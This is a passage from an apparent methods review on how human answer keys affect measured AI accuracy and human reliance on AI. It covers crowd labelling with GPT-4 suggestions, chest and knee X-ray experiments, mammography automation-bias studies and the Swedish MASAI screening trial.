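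Both explanations predict that the crowd will move towards GPT-4, so the movement doesn't show which is right. The only other human answer key in the experiment is the unassisted majority, whose reliability is itself in doubt. The workers did about equally well on comprehension questions with and without suggestions. But the researchers had chosen questions on which nearly everyone in the pilot agreed, so these would mainly detect people who had stopped reading.

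A third set of labels could settle this if it came from people who knew the codebook well and had seen no suggestions. The community workers who devised the codebook had labelled quotes themselves, but the experiment used the crowd's majority labels instead. Comparing the GPT-4 crowd with the Llama crowd would also help, because the two models' labels often differed, with an F1 of .62 when one was scored against the other. If each crowd agreed with its own model on the quotes where the models differed, at least one crowd was following a wrong suggestion, assuming those quotes have a right label.

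If the suggestions mostly corrected the crowd, .79 may be closer than .47 to GPT-4's real performance. If they mostly anchored the crowd, a key made from the assisted labels will count GPT-4's mistakes as correct, both for GPT-4 and for any reviewers who follow it.

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) had already found a similar shift among experts. Four international policy experts assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India, each working on one transcript with GPT-4's suggestions and on another without. The average kappa between expert and model was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. GPT-4's measured precision rose from 44.0% to 71.4% and its recall from 57.7% to 79.5%, so its F1 rose from roughly .50 to .75. All four experts agreed more with the model when they had seen its suggestions, but the increase in kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.55.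 Unlike the online workers, the experts also worked much faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute compared with 96 (excluding one expert whose work was interrupted).

Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts, because nothing else differed systematically between the two settings. That is a good argument that the suggestions caused the agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement was mistaken, since good suggestions that persuaded the experts would produce the same numbers. The sample of four people and four transcripts is also very small.

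An earlier stage of the study gives better evidence that suggestions can narrow people's thinking. Two of the experts drew up a list of topics with GPT-4's list of 22 in front of them, and the other two worked unaided. The first pair mostly merged or deleted GPT-4's topics and ended with 12, while the second pair ended with 27. All four then negotiated a final list of 20, including five topics that GPT-4 had missed entirely, among them policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping.

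Choi and colleagues treat the final list as their gold standard, and by their count GPT-4 covered 15 of its 20 topics. Half of the people who negotiated the list had started from GPT-4's version, so this figure is partly circular.

### Keys made by checking the AI's work

Teams that build datasets have a practical reason to show people the AI's answers, because checking can be quicker than labelling. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to label Polish texts for 24 emotions and similar qualities, and asked two people to assess a sample. The assessors first corrected the model's labels on 40 texts, then tried labelling without seeing the model's answers. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to having them correct the model's labels for another 160 texts.

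The decision is understandable, but a trial with two annotators and no written definitions is weak support for it. In the published results, each annotator agrees with the model slightly more than with the other annotator (.82 and .80 against .79, on a measure equivalent to F1). One would expect this if both relied on the model, although differences this small may mean nothing.

Showing people the AI's draft may do little harm when the labels record plain facts. *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details such as tumour grade from 893 surgical pathology reports. Two pathologists labelled all the reports with the model's draft in view, and also labelled 196 of them without it. Agreement was almost the same either way, with an average difference in kappa of 0.015 and a median difference of zero. The pathologists could usually find the answer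 in the report, so they needed the draft less than someone judging a stranger's motives would.

Even so, Chow and colleagues' main accuracy figure for the model, 92.0%, comes from scoring it against labels that the pathologists made while they could see its draft. The check on 196 reports makes this circularity less worrying but doesn't remove it, because kappa can stay the same while the labels change.

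The *WhoSaidIt* team had its annotators record their own judgement before they saw the model's output. This preserves an unassisted label for every item, and the model's output can still reveal what people missed. But an expert then reviewed a subset chosen mainly for disagreements, and the team used the resulting labels as its reference. This method has the same weakness as discrepant analysis.

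### What happens to disagreement

Dataset builders often cite agreement between annotators as a sign of quality, but Schroeder and colleagues point out that showing annotators the same suggestions inflates it. Shared suggestions can also hide disagreement that the dataset's users wanted to know about. If five people read a remark about vaccines in three different ways, that range of readings is useful information about the remark, and it may be lost if a shared suggestion leads them all to the same answer.

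However, some of the lost variety is only carelessness. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) tried to separate carelessness from real disagreement in a pilot study. Eighteen people marked events in surveillance-style videos, gave each event a label and classified it as normal or abnormal. Each person annotated five videos with an AI's suggested segments and labels, which they could edit, and five without.

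The AI's suggestions cut the average time per video from 190 to 146 seconds and increased agreement between annotators. The variety of the labels changed only slightly. Gutiérrez and colleagues therefore think that people used the suggestions mainly to mark where events begin and end, where disagreement is not very informative. They do not rule out that the AI also influenced the labels in subtler ways.

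Gutiérrez and colleagues also compared each annotation with the consensus of the six people who had worked on the same video, and found about the same level of agreement with and without AI suggestions. But each annotation had helped form the consensus it was scored against. They acknowledge this and do not treat the result as evidence that the AI had no influence.

### One set of X-ray decisions under two keys

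In all of these labelling experiments, the people who made the human answer keys were either the same people whose work was compared with them or others from the same pool. But in Baltay and colleagues' study of 51 students and 50 knee X-rays, where the counts of over-reliance changed with the answer key, a radiologist and two trainees graded the X-rays separately from the students. Their grades made it possible to rescore the students' decisions and see whether the gain over humans alone changed.

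The study used a crossover design. Each student judged all 50 X-rays once with the AI and once without it, 28 days apart, and about half began with the AI. Comparing students with themselves removes differences in ability between groups, and varying the order guards against an advantage for whichever condition comes second. Of the 68 students who enrolled, 17 missed the second session and do not appear in the results.

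In the AI session, students first gave their own answer. They then saw the AI's answer, a confidence score and a coloured map of the areas that had influenced the AI's answer, and could change their own. The AI had been trained on other X-rays in the same public repository. Baltay and colleagues chose the 50 test images so that the AI's answers matched the repository's labels on 35 of them, because an AI that was nearly always right would have given students few wrong answers to follow.

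The repository grades knees from 0, for no arthritis, to 4. Grade 1 means the signs are doubtful, and Baltay and colleagues left those images out of their sample. All 50 images were therefore clear cases according to the repository, 25 healthy and 25 arthritic. The researchers convened the panel after noticing that the repository's labels, the students and the AI disagreed systematically on some images. The panel members graded the images separately, then discussed the ones they disagreed on. They put 23 of the 50 in grade 1, kept only six as healthy and judged 21 arthritic.

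The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when scored against the repository's labels, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). On the 27 images the panel could settle, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.178 in the main analysis).

Baltay and colleagues tried three ways of handling the 23 indeterminate images: leaving them out, counting them all as healthy (a cautious clinical convention), and counting them all as arthritic. The results are odds ratios, which divide the odds of a right answer with the AI by the odds without it, so 1 means no effect. The ratio was 1.23 under the repository's labels, 1.16 with the indeterminate images left out, 1.02 when they counted as healthy, and 1.11 when they counted as arthritic. None of these three methods showed a statistically significant gain in the main analysis.

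Because the students answered before and after seeing the AI's output, the researchers could also count how often it helped or harmed them.

| Images scored | Answer key | Wrong answers put right | Right answers made wrong | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Repository | 184 | 59 | +4.9 points |
| 23 indeterminate | Repository | 116 | 26 | +7.7 points |
| 27 settled | Repository | 68 | 33 | +2.5 points |
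| 27 settled | Panel | 61 | 40 | +1.5 points |

The AI appeared to help most on the images that the panel could not settle. Students changed their answers on 12% of the decisions about those images, compared with 7% for the others, and most of these changes brought their answers into line with the repository. On the unsettled images, that made the students more accurate only if the repository was right.

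The table also shows that the choice of images accounts for more of the shrinkage than the choice of labels. Dropping the 23 images reduces the gain from 4.9 points to 2.5, and switching to the panel's labels reduces it further to 1.5. The last two rows count the same 101 changes of mind. Baltay and colleagues note that even the repository's own labels give no significant gain on the 27 images (an odds ratio of 1.14, p = 0.087). The two treatments that keep all 50 images provide the direct test of relabelling.

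The AI may still have helped on the settled images. There are fewer of them, so a real gain is harder to distinguish from chance, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.93 to 1.45) includes the 1.23 found under the repository's labels. Two secondary tests, including the before-and-after comparison in the table's last row (p = 0.046), found a small gain on these images.

Raw accuracy is also a poor measure for a set with 21 arthritic knees and six healthy ones, since calling every knee arthritic would score 77.8%. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 76.4% to 81.0%. That gain is nearly as large as the original one, but it comes mostly from the six healthy images.

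The choice of answer key even changed whether students with AI help beat both the AI alone and students without help. Under the repository's labels, the AI alone scored 70.0%, which was better than the assisted students. On the panel's 27 images, the assisted students scored 80.8%, slightly better than the AI alone, at 77.8%, and better than the unassisted students. That is too few images to prove complementarity, but the two results would lead a manager deciding whether to keep the human reviewers to opposite conclusions.

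Under the panel's key, which left out the indeterminate images, under-reliance fell from 19.1% to 11.4% of assisted decisions, and over-reliance also fell, so the students looked better at judging when to trust the AI.

The panel members agreed even less about the exact grade than about whether a knee was arthritic, with a kappa of 0.181 on the five grades before their discussion. They sometimes gave different final grades to images that had received identical individual ratings. Their grades were also more severe on average than those in the repository, so a stricter standard, rather than errors in the repository, could explain much of the difference. Baltay and colleagues claim only that the conclusions changed depending on which of two expert answer keys was used.

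The researchers also found no sign in these images that the AI shared the repository's mistakes. On the 28 images where the panel disagreed with the repository's label, the AI's answer matched that label on 17, or 61%, compared with 82% on the rest. But their choice of images fixed the AI's mix of errors, so the sample cannot show whether an AI trained on the repository generally learns its mistakes. The participants were teenagers without medical training, and professional radiologists might respond differently to the AI and the doubtful images.

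The students had also taken a personality test. Under the repository's labels, extraverted students were less accurate, and the result remained significant after a correction for testing several traits. Under the panel's labels, the association reversed direction and was no longer significant. Neuroticism then had the strongest link to accuracy, but that link was not significant after the correction. Baltay and colleagues draw no conclusion about personality from this. Beck and colleagues' finding about sceptics is better supported because experts could establish the emissions figures from written rules. An organisation that chose reviewers by their scores on disputed cases might select different people if it used a different answer key.

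## Radiology experiments scored against expert panels

The students in the knee X-ray study had no medical training. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first issued in 2023, revised in August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues report a much larger experiment with professional radiologists and chest X-rays. They wanted to know whether an AI that outperforms most radiologists should assist them, or decide some cases alone and leave the rest to people.

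### Four conditions and a panel of five

Most of the 227 participants came from companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 were staff of a Vietnamese hospital group. They read the X-rays of 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals. For each possible finding, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a patch in the lungs that may be fluid, pus or blood) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

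In the experiment's four conditions, participants saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's prediction, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model that was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gave a probability for each finding from the image alone. The clinical history contained vital signs, laboratory results and the referring doctor's notes.

Every radiologist worked in all four conditions, but the researchers repeated cases in three different ways:

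- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 per condition, and never saw the same patient twice. Memory could not affect their answers, but nobody can tell how the AI changed a given radiologist's opinion of a given patient.
- The 33 in Vietnam read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart.
- The other 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. They could not remember a prediction they had not yet seen, though a second look might help by itself.

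The results were similar in all three groups. The Vietnamese radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session, so the breaks between sessions seem to have worked.

The answer key came from five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience. They estimated the probability of each finding for all 324 patients, using the X-ray and the clinical history but not the AI. A finding counts as present if their average estimate is above 50%.

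Agarwal and colleagues call this key a "diagnostic standard" and avoid the term "ground truth". Most chest conditions have no definitive test. An enlarged heart, for example, shows up only in images, during surgery or at autopsy. When a test exists, doctors decide whether to order it partly based on what a radiologist saw, which is the partial verification problem again. The paper therefore uses "accuracy" to mean agreement with the panel. The researchers argue that patients would probably benefit if diagnoses came closer to the consensus of several experienced specialists, and note that the US Food and Drug Administration often uses similar panels to assess medical AI.

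### No average gain from a better-than-average AI

The researchers ranked the AI and the radiologists by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's unassisted probability with the AI's reached 0.88, so each estimate contained information the other lacked.

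The radiologists did not achieve this gain when they saw the AI's predictions. With the X-ray alone, their stated probabilities were on average 22.6 percentage points away from the key, which is always 0% or 100%. Adding the AI's predictions raised this error by 0.3 points (standard error 0.4), which is not a detectable effect. Adding the clinical history reduced the error by 0.9 points, or 4%.

The AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to its own, so they had not ignored it. Their average performance stayed flat because gains on some cases cancelled losses on others. They did better with the AI when it gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when its predicted probability was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure but harmed the performance of those already confident that nothing was there.

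### The same readings under other keys

Agarwal and colleagues also scored the readings against several alternative answer keys. Two of these used the other participants' unassisted readings instead of the specialists' readings, with about 16 per case when those participants had the clinical history. In the table, a negative number means the addition reduced the error of radiologists who otherwise had only the X-ray. The standard errors are about 0.4 points.

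| Answer key | Share of radiologists the AI beats | Effect of AI on error | Effect of clinical history on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, present if average is above 50% | 78% | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Specialists, present if average is above 30% | 78% | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Specialists, clear cases only | 61% | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Other participants who saw the history | 43% | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other participants who saw only the X-ray | 48% | +1.9 | +0.3 |

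The AI beats 78% of the participating radiologists when scored against the specialists' key, but falls slightly below the middle of the group when scored against a key made by the participants themselves. This would be expected if the participants share habits that the specialists don't have. The two groups clearly differ on whether an X-ray is abnormal at all, since the specialists' key classes 19% of the cases as abnormal and the participants' key classes 51%.

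The measured benefit of the clinical history also depends on who made the answer key. The specialists had read the history, so radiologists who had read it too were more likely to match their key. The benefit disappears under the key made by people who saw only the X-ray. The history does contain real information, since an opacity in a patient with a persistent cough is more likely to be pneumonia. But the size of the measured gain partly reflects what information the panel had.

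The AI's average effect ranges from no change to a clear loss of 1.9 points. Scoring against the specialists' average probability, unrounded, gives a small gain of 0.6 points. Changing the answer key can easily produce differences this small. Flipping a label turns an error of 20 points into one of 80, so the earlier limit of 2e on the bias applies here too, and the participants' keys differ from the specialists' on about 11% of labels. There is no substantial average gain under any of these scoring methods. Agarwal and colleagues report that the pattern of gains from confident predictions and losses from uncertain ones also held across answer keys.

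### How extra information can make a reader worse

Somebody who used information perfectly could not do worse on average for having more of it. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their opinions:

log O₁ = b · log L + d · log O₀

O₀ is the radiologist's odds that the finding is present based on their own reading, and O₁ is their odds after seeing the AI's prediction. L, the strength of the AI's evidence, is how many times more likely its prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. An ideal reader would have b and d equal to 1 and would calculate L only among patients who look the same to the radiologist.

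Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d, so the radiologist gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own. In this model, automation bias is the reverse. Signal dependence neglect is a mistake about L. The radiologist and the AI looked at the same image, so the radiologist has already taken into account part of what the AI reports. A radiologist who makes this mistake uses the value of L for patients in general, as if the AI had examined separate evidence.

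In an invented example, 150 of 1,000 patients have an airspace opacity. The AI gives a middling prediction for 45 of those 150 (30%) and for 85 of the other 850 (10%), so L is 3 for patients in general. A radiologist notices a faint shadow in 100 of the patients, 30 of whom have an opacity. The AI responds to the same shadow and gives a middling prediction for 15 of those 30 (50%) and 35 of the other 70 (50%). L is therefore 1 among patients with the shadow, and a middling prediction leaves their probability of an opacity at 30%.

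A radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence counts the shadow twice, multiplying odds of 30 to 70 by 3 and arriving at 56%. Discounting the AI reduces this mistake but may not prevent the wrong decision. With b at 0.26 and d at 1, the radiologist arrives at 36%. In the experiment, the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, which implies recommending follow-up when the probability is above 33%. The prediction would therefore change the decision even though it added no new information.

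Automation neglect alone could not cause this kind of harm. A radiologist who uses the right L and keeps d at 1, but gives the AI too little weight, will adjust their assessment in the right direction, but by too little. If this changes their decision, the new decision will be the one an ideal reader would make.

The version of the model that best fitted the data included both mistakes, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. It was also the only version that reproduced the losses from uncertain predictions. The AI increased the average error by 4.2 points in the 22.5% of readings where the general L and the correct one pointed in opposite directions. In another 25.1%, the general L pointed the right way and was no stronger than it should have been, and the average error fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52.4%, it was too strong, and the average error rose by 3.2 points. These changes nearly cancel,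 so the average effect is close to zero.

The evidence for signal dependence neglect is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. When the researchers adjusted the radiologists' unassisted probabilities to match how often the panel found disease, the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading. Both are still below 1, but they are nearly equal, so there is little remaining neglect of the AI relative to the radiologist's own reading. The version with signal dependence neglect still fitted best, though the researchers had not registered the model in advance. The estimate of b also depends on the panel, because L measures how well the AI predicts the panel's opinion. If the AI were less accurate than the panel's labels imply, its evidence would deserve less weight and the same behaviour would look less like neglect.

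### A person or the AI, but rarely an assisted person

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out whether the AI alone, an unassisted radiologist or an assisted radiologist should decide each case, given the AI's prediction. They chose the option with the lowest total cost, which is the expected cost of errors plus $10 whenever a radiologist reads the case.

For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a missed finding costs far more, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. When the AI is confident that there is no opacity, its prediction helps radiologists, but the AI alone does even better and costs nothing. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists outperform it, and they do best without seeing its prediction. As a result, few cases should go to a radiologist who sees the prediction.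 Ideal readers would work with the AI far more often, so better training might change these recommendations.

This is a form of routing, and it depends on the answer key as much as the accuracy figures do. The researchers repeated the calculation for the other main finding and with a different cost of time, but not with another key. The AI would presumably decide fewer cases under a key by which it scored below the average radiologist. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the routed cases as they read the mixed ones in the experiment, although they might behave differently if they knew a case was difficult for the AI.

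The paper's comparison does not include pooling the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unassisted probability. Radiologists might answer strategically if they knew a formula would adjust their answers, and Agarwal and colleagues leave that for later research. But the AUC of 0.88 suggests that pooling could outperform the AI alone.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the paper, has since argued in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol for separate roles for radiologists and AI. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), he describes radiology as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

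### Experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions

Other experiments study how much radiologists depend on AI by deliberately making it wrong often. The best known is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

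| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. But every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these mistakes they would have made alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that a simulated system with 12 errors in 40 cases cannot show how radiologists respond to a product in daily use.

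Later studies have had a similar problem with the baseline. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology trainees, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. That definition includes mistakes the trainees would have made without the AI.

Other researchers have collected real mistakes by commercial software and compared readings with and without the software. A team led by Yan Chen published a pilot study of this kind in July 2026, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with the AI. Median sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked at these images slightly less intently.

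The AI's false alarms did not have the same effect. On the 14 healthy cases where the AI had marked something suspicious, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. The software gave each mark a score out of 100, and low scores may have reassured readers. On one healthy mammogram with marks scored at 10 and 35, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI and two did with it. But all readers worked unaided first, so familiarity with the images could also explain some of the improvement.

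False alarms misled inexperienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, by Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025). Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, in 20 scans with and without commercial software. Half of the scans contained a false alarm. The three least experienced readers were certain that the falsely flagged spots were harmless in 19 of 30 ratings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 either way.

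The software also found aneurysms that the inexperienced readers had missed. With its help, their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but the sample was so small that this drop could be due to chance. Two senior neuroradiologists provided the reference answers and agreed on every scan, but only one patient had had the more invasive examination that could have confirmed their judgement.

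Some radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel obliged, for legal reasons, to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it. A follow-up recommendation may therefore overstate how much the AI has changed the radiologist's opinion.

### Too little weight on average, too much on the AI's errors

Agarwal and colleagues found in the chest X-ray experiment that radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and Dratsch and colleagues found that radiologists followed an AI's wrong suggestions. Both findings can be true because the weight b describes behaviour across all cases, while planted-error experiments look at what happens when the AI is wrong. Anyone who gives the AI any weight will do worse on some of those cases.

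Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of cancer at 60% before seeing the AI's output, and that output is 50 times more likely for a healthy patient than for one with cancer. If the radiologist gives the AI's evidence a weight (b) of 0.26 and their own reading a weight (d) of 1, their estimate falls to 35%, and the patient may be sent home. If the patient does have cancer, an evaluator will record this as over-reliance on the AI. Yet giving the AI's evidence its full weight would have lowered the estimate to 3%, which is even further from the correct answer.

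The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study also made both mistakes. When the right rating was on the screen, radiologists at every level of experience still chose a different one nearly a fifth of the time, which counts as under-reliance. Other evidence also suggests that radiologists don't simply obey software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study, a second reader saw a first opinion from either an AI or a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI.

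The same pattern appears within the chest X-ray experiment. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 of the experiment's participants and all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions. In 176,130 assessments, the AI's probability was within 20 points of the specialists' average, and seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. In 371 assessments, the AI was more than 80 points off, and seeing its probability increased their error by 16.8 points. An experiment using only cases like those 371 would find severe automation bias among the same radiologists who, on average, gave the AI too little weight. Its result would also depend heavily on the panel being right about those cases.

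The proportion of wrong suggestions therefore largely determines whether an experiment finds that AI helps. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 experiment with X-rays, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would help overall if it was right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, the threshold is about 42%. Planted errors are useful for discovering how people fail, but researchers have to weight their effect on overall accuracy by how often the AI makes such errors in practice.

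Signal dependence neglect also makes radiologists overreact to some predictions, even if they give the AI little weight on average. The form of the output may matter too. Dratsch's participants saw a rating, and RSNA reports that Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output to reduce automation bias. The chest X-ray experiment did display probabilities, and uncertain predictions still did harm.

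### Which radiologists benefit

In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI on the two main findings. A hospital would like to know in advance which radiologists will improve, but Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict how much a radiologist gained overall. In the mammography and aneurysm experiments, experience did offer some protection against wrong AI suggestions.

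These results are compatible because inexperienced readers may lose more when the AI is wrong and also gain more when it is right, as they did with the aneurysms. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of three-dimensional breast imaging, likewise found no significant improvement with AI help for junior or senior radiologists.

Less accurate radiologists have more room to improve, but analysts can easily overestimate how much they improve. A radiologist who happens to misread an X-ray without the AI will probably do better on a second attempt, with or without help. Weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more when Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure both unassisted skill and improvement, but the association between the two was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases. Radiologists who were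 better without the AI generally remained better with it.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a clearer pattern by including calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. Across all 227 radiologists, those whose unassisted accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained, on average, 0.69 points more from the AI than others who were equally well calibrated. Those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more than others who were equally accurate. Radiologists who know how often they are wrong may be better at deciding when to rely on the AI, but these associations don't show that training in calibration would help.

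Both associations held when other radiologists' readings replaced the specialists' readings as the answer key. In a subset of 140 radiologists, the associations were weaker and no longer distinguishable from chance. A finer measure of calibration showed no clear link.

Martin also reports that average accuracy rose from 90.1% without the AI to 90.6% with it. This average counts yes-or-no answers on all 15 findings, most of which are rare, so the rise may not be the gain that Agarwal and colleagues did not find. Excluding support devices and the overall judgement of whether an X-ray is abnormal, only 4.3% of the answers in the specialists' key are "present". A reader who answered "absent" every time would score almost 96% on these findings, so the half-point rise could come from fewer false alarms, without readers finding any more disease.

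## Breast screening trials scored by later cancers

The chest X-ray experiment needed a panel because most chest conditions have no definitive test. In breast screening, however, a biopsy can settle whether a woman has cancer after radiologists recall her for a suspicious mammogram.

Verification is still partial because women who aren't recalled don't get a biopsy, but some of their cancers are diagnosed later. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Swedish cancer registries record these cancers regardless of how the mammogram was read, so researchers can count some of what screening missed. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) explains that some interval cancers went unnoticed at screening but others are new and more aggressive,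 so the count includes cancers that screening didn't miss. It can also leave out slow-growing tumours that the radiologists overlooked, since these may cause no symptoms before the next round.

### How MASAI sorted women and scans

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that, between April 2021 and December 2022, software at four Swedish sites randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 80 to AI-supported screening or to the usual double reading by two radiologists. Another 172 women declined to take part. The software assigned women after their mammograms, and neither the women nor the staff who took the images knew which group a woman was in. The 16 radiologists knew which group's scans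 they were reading. They rolled a die before each session to choose the group, so the same radiologists read scans from both.

In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. On scans scored 8 or higher, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to read the scan before turning the marks on. They were also told to recall women with the riskiest 1% of scans, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

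Hernström and colleagues deliberately encouraged some deference to the scores to create a "beneficial bias". Radiologists who know that cancer is common among high-scoring scans should overlook fewer cancers there and raise fewer false alarms among low-scoring ones.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, added the results from two years of follow-up.

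| | AI-supported screening | Double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) or p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | p = 0.031 |
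| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | p = 0.88 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |

The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate. The aim was to show non-inferiority, meaning that the AI group's rate was no more than 20% higher than the other group's, a margin fixed in advance. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so AI-supported screening met the non-inferiority test, but the trial does not establish that the AI prevented any interval cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, lists a reduction in interval cancers among its key takeaways but also quotes the researchers' statement that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

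Randomisation made this comparison possible without a correct answer for every woman. It should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group. If one way of reading mammograms misses more cancers, more should turn up later in that group.

### What the additional cancers are worth

The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Adding the cancers found at screening brings the totals to 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance would produce a gap that large between two random groups only about 2% of the time. It is more likely that AI-supported screening found the kind of tumours that were still undiscovered in the other group after two years.

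Some of those undiscovered tumours will make women ill, and finding them early may help. Others would never have caused harm, and finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. It exposes a woman to treatment she does not need. A biopsy can't identify these cases because it shows what the cells are now, not what they would have done if left alone.

Overdiagnosis also inflates sensitivity, which in these trials is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For the AI group this is 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for double reading. If all 76 additional cancers had been harmless and the AI had prevented no interval cancers, leaving 93 in each group, its sensitivity would still have been 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the measured improvement could therefore have occurred without the AI preventing any interval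 cancers. The reference standard differs between the two groups, because a harmless tumour counts as a correctly found cancer if somebody recalls the woman and as a healthy breast if nobody does.

The problem is most obvious for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Screening found 68 of these in the AI group and 45 in the other group. The trial's figures imply that only seven more in the AI group and four more in the other appeared later as interval cancers, so sensitivity for in situ cancer was about the same in both groups (91% and 92%). Interval cancers can't show whether finding 23 more in situ cancers in the AI group did any good.

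Hernström and colleagues reasonably reply that 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive. Each group had three low-grade cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, the most common kind of in situ cancer. About half of the additional in situ cases were high-grade, and high-grade cases often become invasive. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, concludes that the additional cancers suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis" because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. These features don't justify that conclusion, because many cancers that would never have grown share them with cancers caught early.

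A fall in advanced cancers would be better evidence. The AI group had 82 tumours larger than 20 mm, including both screening and interval cancers, compared with 96 in the double-reading group. Finding extra harmless small tumours could not explain that difference, but chance easily could. Later screening rounds should also help. If the AI found dangerous cancers early, the double-reading group's total number of cancers should gradually catch up, but if it found harmless ones, much of the gap should remain.

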